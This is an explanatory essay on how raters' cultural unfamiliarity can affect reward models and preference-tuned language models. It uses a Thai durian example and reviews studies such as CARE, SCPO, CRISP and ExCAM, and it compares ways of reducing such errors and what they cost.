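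Their measure concerns broad values like love and achievement, which come up in many kinds of conversation. A fact about one Thai fruit might come up in only a handful of pairs, so the base model probably has even more influence there. If the base model already has good information about durian, a few mistaken labels might have little effect, but if it lacks that information, it might still prefer the department store after a few correct ones.

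A reward model can judge answers in languages that its raters never saw. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model built on a multilingual base model but trained only on English preferences. The reward model picked the better answer 88% of the time across the languages of M-RewardBench. If such a model misjudges an answer in Danish, the error cannot come from a rater mislabelling Danish text, though it might come from a mistaken English label.

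The answers that developers offer for comparison also limit what models can learn from ratings. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in the two popular datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. So for 9,453 prompts, they generated pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They made one version of the data in which the supporting answer was always preferred and another in which the opposing answer always was.

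With these pairs, DPO strongly reinforced a position the model already leaned towards, and moved the model part of the way towards the opposite position. PPO, a widely used algorithm for tuning with a reward model, barely changed the model's position on immigration in either case. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model allowed larger changes. The calculation for the Golden Pillow pair, in which a small lead among raters became odds of 38 to 1, assumed a weak penalty and perfect training. This experiment shows that the effect can be much smaller in practice.

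If raters are the cause, changing only the raters should change the tuned model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes such an experiment with seven model architectures. Models tuned on women's feedback produced less toxic text than models tuned on men's (a pooled effect of −0.035, p = 0.002). The experiment also compared feedback from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black raters.

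This experiment is the best evidence here that differences between raters can carry over into a tuned model. But the groups differed in gender, politics and ethnicity, so it doesn't show what would happen if one group knew a culture and the other didn't.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that researchers in 2025 traced part of the sameness of tuned models' writing to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. Familiar here means predictable wording, which is different from knowing a culture, and a rater can prefer a predictable sentence without making any mistake about its content. The 2026 study itself found that later training made models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed their preferences when they judged other text.

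*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to connecting labels with reward models, on matters of style. It compares reward models' preferences with people's on answers edited to change only one feature. It also looks for imbalances in the same features between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data. Together, these tests can show that a reward model overvalues a feature and that its training data could have taught it to. Applying the method to culture would also require verified answers, because an imbalance alone can't show that the raters were wrong.

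Guidelines are the hardest cause to rule out. Ahmed's account of the raters in Bangladesh suggests that rules can override what a rater knows, and the 2019 experiment on tweets showed that different instructions can change labels. To measure how guidelines affect a model, researchers would have to give comparable raters different guidelines for the same answers and then tune a model on each set of labels, which none of the experiments described here did.

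No published study appears to trace an error verified to come from a rater's cultural unfamiliarity through training to a tuned model's answer. Such a study would need a record of what each rater knew and chose, and copies of the model from before and after training on those choices. For the most widely used chatbots, only the companies that built them could have all of this.

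## What reduces the error, and at what cost

The obvious way to get the traveller's question right is to ask Thai people to rate the answers. Later in the process, a developer can train the reward model using the record of who gave each rating, or replace the raters with an AI judge whose training text covers durian.

### Ratings by native speakers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with about 31,700 answers. The questions cover named things such as dishes ("entities"), opinions about those things, social norms, everyday commonsense, and language, proverbs and slang ("literacy"). Most came from existing datasets, after native speakers had removed general questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. The paper describes the questions as about Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures, but its breakdown assigns 1,245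 of them to other cultures, such as American or German.

The existing datasets had little on norms and everyday life. To fill the gap, native speakers studying abroad searched social media for phrases like "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad", and wrote questions based on what they found. People who have never left a culture may not notice which of its customs need explaining, as with the Indian reader who saw only one meaning in the wedding letter. Students abroad have lived both in their own culture and outside it.

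Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers then ranked the answers to each question by cultural appropriateness and scored each answer from 1 to 10. Nine of the answers to each question came from different language models. Nine more native speakers rated samples of 75 questions each and agreed closely with the original raters (0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers paired the highest-scored answer to each question with the lowest-scored one. They used DPO to tune four small open models on these pairs, separately for each language, and tested them on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the models' answers out of 10 against human-written answers. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

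| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, by 0.01 to 1.10 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning mainly helps models that already have some knowledge of the culture. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, since its score on Chinese entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Llama's results fit less well, because it started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained the most.

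Further training on Japanese text helped a weak model more than extra ratings did. It raised Llama's score on the Japanese questions from 2.63 to 5.69, and tuning on CARE then added only 0.32.

CARE does not compare in-culture raters with outsiders scoring the same answers, so its gains could come from the questions as much as from the people who rated the answers. Two other comparisons in the paper suggest that the questions matter a great deal. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 also has Chinese ratings by fluent readers of Chinese, but on general subjects, and tuning on those lowered the Chinese scores of three of the four models. CARE also tests MAPO, in which the model generates its own answers and an automatic translation score picks the better ones. Using CARE's questions without the native speakers' ratings, MAPO raised scores by an average of 0.27 points across the four models and three cultures,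 compared with 0.38 for tuning on the ratings.

### Getting the question to someone who knows

Hiring Thai raters helps little if the traveller's question goes to someone else. In the earlier voting example, where one rater in ten knew durian, a majority of three was right 37% of the time. If all three know the fruit, the majority is right 99% of the time. If the developer's sorting system recognises only half of such questions as Thai and sends the rest to the general pool, the majority is right on 68% of them overall.

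It is unclear how well real sorting systems work, since Meta has not published error rates for its routing of Arabic posts. CARE avoided sorting by having native speakers choose or write the questions, which is a good way to build a dataset but doesn't help sort incoming messages from users.

A cheaper option is to ask raters how well they know the material, as Chomphooyod and colleagues did. But raters can only report gaps they have noticed. A rater who wrongly believes that a Golden Pillow is bedding will still say they understand the question.

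Abstention has the same weakness, and can even make the remaining ratings less accurate overall. In the voting example, outsiders correctly chose the fruit stall 35% of the time. Suppose that 30% of them feel unsure and would be right half the time if they guessed. The other 70% feel sure, and must be right only 29% of the time to produce the 35% average. If the unsure outsiders abstain, the accuracy of the whole pool falls from 41% to 38%, because the outsiders who still vote are right less often than those who abstain.

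The abstentions would still be useful as a warning. In this example, 27% of the pool would have declined to answer, which is a good reason to send the question to someone else. The benefit depends on who that is, because another rater from the same country, the replacement Lee and colleagues used, may know no more.

### Time to look things up

CARE has some evidence on what a paid search could add. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which questions they could answer without looking anything up. They also had GPT-4o score the pages in the top ten Google results for each question out of 10, and kept the best score. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions native speakers said they could answer, followed by the average best score.

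| Type of question | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 50%; 5.6 | 70%; 5.9 | 17%; 3.4 |
| Opinion | 53%; 4.5 | 90%; 3.1 | 87%; 2.8 |
| Norms | 96%; 2.7 | 100%; 2.3 | 87%; 2.6 |
| Commonsense | 100%; 2.9 | 90%; 3.0 | 93%; 3.0 |
| Literacy | 56%; 6.5 | 20%; 7.2 | 23%; 3.0 |

In Chinese and Arabic, searching worked best on the topics native speakers knew least about. An Arab rater who doesn't recognise a proverb can probably find it by searching. An outsider may search for a long time to learn whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. English searches did find better pages on such matters than Chinese ones, since foreigners ask about them and locals have little reason to.

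So it is worth paying in-culture raters to search too, but searching can't replace the everyday experience an outsider lacks. The figures for native speakers rely on their own reports of what they knew. The page scores may also understate what a patient reader could find, because GPT-4o marked down pages that didn't answer the question directly. CARE paid its raters $18 an hour but didn't test whether more time improved the ratings.

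### Training on who disagreed

After collecting ratings, a developer who has recorded where each rater comes from can train a separate reward model for each group. But small groups supply few ratings, and most of those concern things everybody agrees on. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) offers a method called SCPO for making better use of these ratings. The paper uses ratings by participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, taken from PRISM, which records each participant's country.

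SCPO starts from an existing "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. This model scores both answers in every pair rated by, say, Mexican participants. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the two scores into the probability that the global model assigns to the Mexican rater's choice. In the basic version, SCPO keeps only the pairs where that probability is below one half, meaning that the global model disagrees with the rater. These pairs make up between a third and a half of the data.

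SCPO then gives each remaining pair a weight:

weight = min(exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β), 1)

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the global model's scores for the answers the rater chose and rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With β = 1, a choice keeps 90% of its weight if the global model scored the rejected answer 0.1 higher than the chosen one, 37% if the gap was 1, and 5% if it was 3. Finally, the developer continues training the global model on these pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

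Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement is likely to be a real cultural difference, while a strong one is more likely to be noise or an extreme view. That is sensible for careless clicks but could do harm when errors come from unfamiliarity. If the global model has learned from outsiders to score the department store 3 points above the fruit stall, a Thai rater's correct choice passes the filter but gets only a twentieth of the weight of an ordinary label, and it would get even less if the model's error were larger.

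The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of new participants from the same country, averaged over the seven countries. The researchers tried two global models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and a larger, newer one called Tülu 3.

| Training on the country's ratings | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model only) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All pairs, equal weight | 62.1% | 62.9% |
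| Filter only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The paper's reported gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico with the OpenAssistant model, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7%. The average gain over ordinary training was 1.3 points at best. With Tülu 3, the full method did worse than using all the pairs. SCPO's filter does pick useful pairs, since its selection gave 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for the same number of pairs chosen at random. Used alone, though, the filter left both models right less than half the time on average. Oh and colleagues suggest that training only on disagreements may tie a model too closely to those disagreements.

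In another test, the researchers compared the reward models' scores with survey answers from four countries. The average match improved from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, though it got slightly worse for Australia. They had picked countries where SCPO had already worked well.

These results provide little evidence about factual questions. PRISM's participants wrote in English, mostly about values and controversies, and the pairs that SCPO emphasised often differed in tone, style or depth. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that some disagreements may be rating mistakes. They call their use of disagreement with a global model "a measurement convenience" and warn against treating it as evidence of authentic cultural values, which would take ethnographic work to establish.

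### Writing the criteria before the verdict

A reward model can go wrong even with good labels if it learns from surface features, such as whether an answer mentions Thailand. Think-as-Locals, a method from Zhang and colleagues, who also built the CARB benchmark, is meant to prevent this. It uses a generative reward model, which reads a prompt and two answers and writes out criteria for judging them in that culture before giving a verdict. For the traveller's question, a useful criterion would be whether the answer correctly identifies the name of a fruit.

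Training uses reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model produces several sets of criteria and verdicts. A verdict gets +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A further reward measures how much more probability the model assigns to the labelled verdict after writing its criteria than when it answers straight away. The algorithm makes outputs more likely if their reward is above their group's average. The training labels came from HelpSteer3, CARE and a set the researchers assembled.

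On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.6% to 78.8%, slightly above a general model more than thirty times its size (76.0%). A 32-billion-parameter version reached 84.3%. After training, the scores were also more sensitive to changes in the central cultural fact and less sensitive to changes in wording.

Much of the improvement came from the data. A rival 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.6% as released and 75.5% after Zhang and colleagues retrained it on comparable data, so writing structured criteria accounts for only about the last 3 points. The method also remains vulnerable to wrong labels. If outsiders had labelled the department store as the better answer, the same training would reward the model for criteria that favour that answer, such as whether the shop sells pillows.

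### Giving the judge the norm

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on what a rater happens to know. The team collected 1,629 cultural norms from three existing datasets and had language models turn them into questions about social situations where the norm matters but nobody states it. One AI agent tried to work out the norm and answer the question. Another, which could see the norm, checked the answer and looked for scenarios that gave the norm away. Other agents revised the scenarios that failed. The finished dataset has 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures.

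Various language models then answered the questions, and a version of GPT, given the relevant norm, scored each answer from 1 to 5. Yuan and colleagues paired the answers, marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and trained two small reward models on the pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

A case about a farewell at a German workplace shows the need for this most clearly. The norm is for the person leaving to open the gift on receiving it. One answer recommends opening it in front of the group, and another recommends thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. General reward models scored the second answer higher. That answer is polite, and a rater who didn't know the custom could easily choose it too.

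To test the reward models, the researchers had each one pick the best of 16 answers to a question. On their own test, NormCompass, the larger CRISP model's picks averaged 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for random picks and 3.83 for the best general reward model. On CultureForest, a test from another project, the CRISP model's picks scored 60.2 and random picks scored 56.9. All seven general reward models scored lower than that.

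They also used CRISP to tune language models. This raised the NormCompass score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 3.27 to 3.69, and to 3.86 when a second model added a reward for basing the answer on the relevant norm. Tuning the same model with a general reward model raised its NormCompass score to 3.52 but cut its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 24.0. Badly formatted answers may explain part of that drop, since Yuan and colleagues give them as the main reason for a much smaller drop elsewhere. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gained modestly on NormCompass and almost nothing on CultureForest.

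No in-culture rater supplied any of the training labels, so the labels can be only as accurate as the lists of norms. A rule about how Germans receive gifts, for example, is a generalisation that plenty of Germans may ignore. NormCompass also favours models trained on this data, because the same GPT model labelled the data and graded the test. On a sample of answers, its grades matched those of human raters about as closely as the raters' grades matched one another (0.73 and 0.70), but agreement that an answer follows a norm doesn't show that the norm is right.

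A developer could give human raters the same help. A one-line note saying that Golden Pillow is a variety of durian would let almost anyone pick the fruit stall, but somebody would first have to realise that the question needed a note.

### AI judges in place of raters

Large language models can answer more questions about more cultures than any human rater can. When Guo and colleagues tested larger models on CARE, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 9.2 out of 10 on Chinese culture, 8.0 on Arab culture and 8.5 on Japanese culture. It scored 7.7 on Japanese entities, where native speakers said they knew 17% of the answers. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but an AI judge could probably identify more Japanese temples and festivals than the average Tokyo resident. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and newer models presumably do better.

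Knowing a fact when asked is easier than noticing a mistake about it in a fluent text. In the JuICE study, the best AI judge found only 48% of the cultural errors that native speakers had marked. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a judge specifically to notice such errors. It reads an instruction and an answer, then marks each error it finds, explains it and rates it as minor (−1 point) or major (−5).

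The training examples came from nine existing tests of cultural knowledge and values. Leiter and colleagues treated the correct answers in those tests as free of error. For examples with errors, they took wrong options from multiple-choice questions or had a language model insert mistakes. On a test set where half the texts contained an error, the best version of ExCAM was right about whether a text had one 80% of the time. Its base model, without this training, was right about 66% of the time. On a smaller sample, ExCAM did significantly better than GPT-5 on six of the nine sources.

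Accuracy on a balanced test set can overstate how useful a judge is when errors are less common. ExCAM missed 28% of the texts with errors and wrongly flagged 13% of those without. Suppose 100 answers in 1,000 contain a cultural error. ExCAM would flag 189 answers, of which 72 would contain an error. It would be a poor replacement for raters, since most of its flags would be false alarms. It looks more useful for choosing which answers to show to in-culture raters, because they would find 72 of the 100 errors by reading 189 answers.

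ExCAM can also inherit mistakes from people. One of its sources is a set of machine-written statements about cultures, checked by Mechanical Turk workers who may not have belonged to those cultures. If the workers let a plausible falsehood pass, ExCAM learned it as true. Leiter and colleagues also acknowledge that training can't give the model knowledge that it neither has nor can infer from what it knows.

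The training data also mixes values with facts. In one example, the model has to answer a survey question as a typical Malaysian. The most common answer in Malaysia was "Not too well", so ExCAM reports "Not well at all" as an error, although some Malaysians may well have chosen it. The researchers warn that this could favour majority opinion.

### Mistakes that AI judges share

Combining several AI judges may not cancel such biases, because the differences between judges can change with the prompt language. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) compared six judges' scores for the same software projects when prompted in eight languages. On average, GPT-4o scored the projects 36 points out of 100 higher than GPT-5.4 with English prompts, but 11 points lower with Spanish prompts. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges switched order between languages. The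 tasks had nothing to do with culture, so the prompt language can distort a judge's scores even when local knowledge is irrelevant.

This correction uses no human labels. For each judge and language, it takes the judge's average score in that language, subtracts the judge's average over all languages and the language's average over all judges, and adds back the overall average. The result is the judge's deviation specific to that language, which the correction subtracts from the judge's scores in that language.

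Suppose judge A averages 80 in English and 60 in Thai, and judge B averages 70 in both. Both judges then average 70 overall, while English averages 75 and Thai averages 65. Judge A's peculiarity in Thai is 60 − 70 − 65 + 70 = −5, and subtracting it raises A's Thai average to 65. Judge B's is +5, so its Thai average falls to 65. The same correction in English brings both judges to 75.

The two judges now agree, but the 10-point gap between the languages remains, and the scores don't show whether the Thai answers are worse or both judges score Thai too harshly. Mahmood and colleagues say that detecting a shift shared by all the judges requires human labels or another outside reference. They also warn that a judge may differ from the rest because it is better in that language, in which case the correction removes its expertise. Correction could likewise remove the expertise of a lone Thai rater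 in a pool of outsiders.

On 700 preference pairs in seven languages, the correction raised the judges' combined agreement with human choices from 68.7% to 76.6%. So it removes some error, at least the kind that differs between judges. AI judges probably also share some mistakes, because they learn from overlapping text and often from similar human ratings, but this experiment doesn't measure how many or show whether those mistakes come from raters.

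### Objections to in-culture rating

If AI judges need an outside reference, people who know the culture are the natural source. A fair objection is that nationality is a poor guide to who those people are. The rater who misjudged the picture of a Sikh classroom came from the relevant country. CARE treats "Arab" as a single culture, and three people rated answers for it.

This objection matters least for facts known nationwide and most for norms and values, which can differ between regions, religions and generations. It also matters for local facts. About 3% of CARE's questions concern something smaller than a nation. The large models scored lower on these than on national questions in 13 of 15 comparisons, though Arabic had only seven such questions.

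Better screening is possible. For a dataset on cultural values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, 2026) considered nationality, ethnicity, length of residence, language, family background and the culture people said they belonged to. They then sought a spread of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. Their estimates of a community's values shifted when they restricted the sample to particular subgroups.

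In-culture raters can also share the same mistake, mainly about facts. If most Malaysian raters have heard only of 1957 as the year of independence, they will reject 1963 as firmly as foreign raters might, and a foreigner with a history book would do better. Shared error is less of a concern for norms, because what people in a place generally expect is most of what makes a norm true. Checking sources is therefore the natural safeguard for facts but a poor one for norms, which fits what Guo and colleagues found when they searched the web.

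In-culture raters mostly disagree about values and less settled norms. CARE's high agreement is not evidence against this, because CARE left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. Even its opinion questions have neutral correct answers. For example, the correct answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't.

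One person also cannot speak for a group, but factual questions don't require that. One Thai rater who knows durian and can point to a source is enough for the traveller's question. A few people from different backgrounds would show whether a norm is general. A developer who wants to know what Thais prefer in the hotel manager's notice about durian in guest rooms needs a proper sample, and even 150 people chosen at random would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Single choices between answers also measure these preferences imprecisely. Yao and colleagues point out that such choices mix values with qualities like fluency and helpfulness, so they asked participants to state their priorities directly.

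These differences largely determine the cost. Suppose one rater takes ten minutes to score the nine answers to a CARE question. At $18 an hour, that is $3 a question, or about $10,500 for the whole dataset and $3,500 for each language. Covering 200 cultures on the same scale would cost around $700,000 in rating time, which a leading laboratory could easily afford. If each question needed 150 raters because it concerned values, the total would exceed $100 million.

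Recruitment may be a harder limit than money. A culture with a hundred thousand members needs about as many questions as one with a hundred million, but it has far fewer people who can rate them and fewer users to justify the effort. Methods that train on group membership have the same problem. Oh and colleagues left out countries with 20 or fewer participants in PRISM, which had no participants from Thailand.
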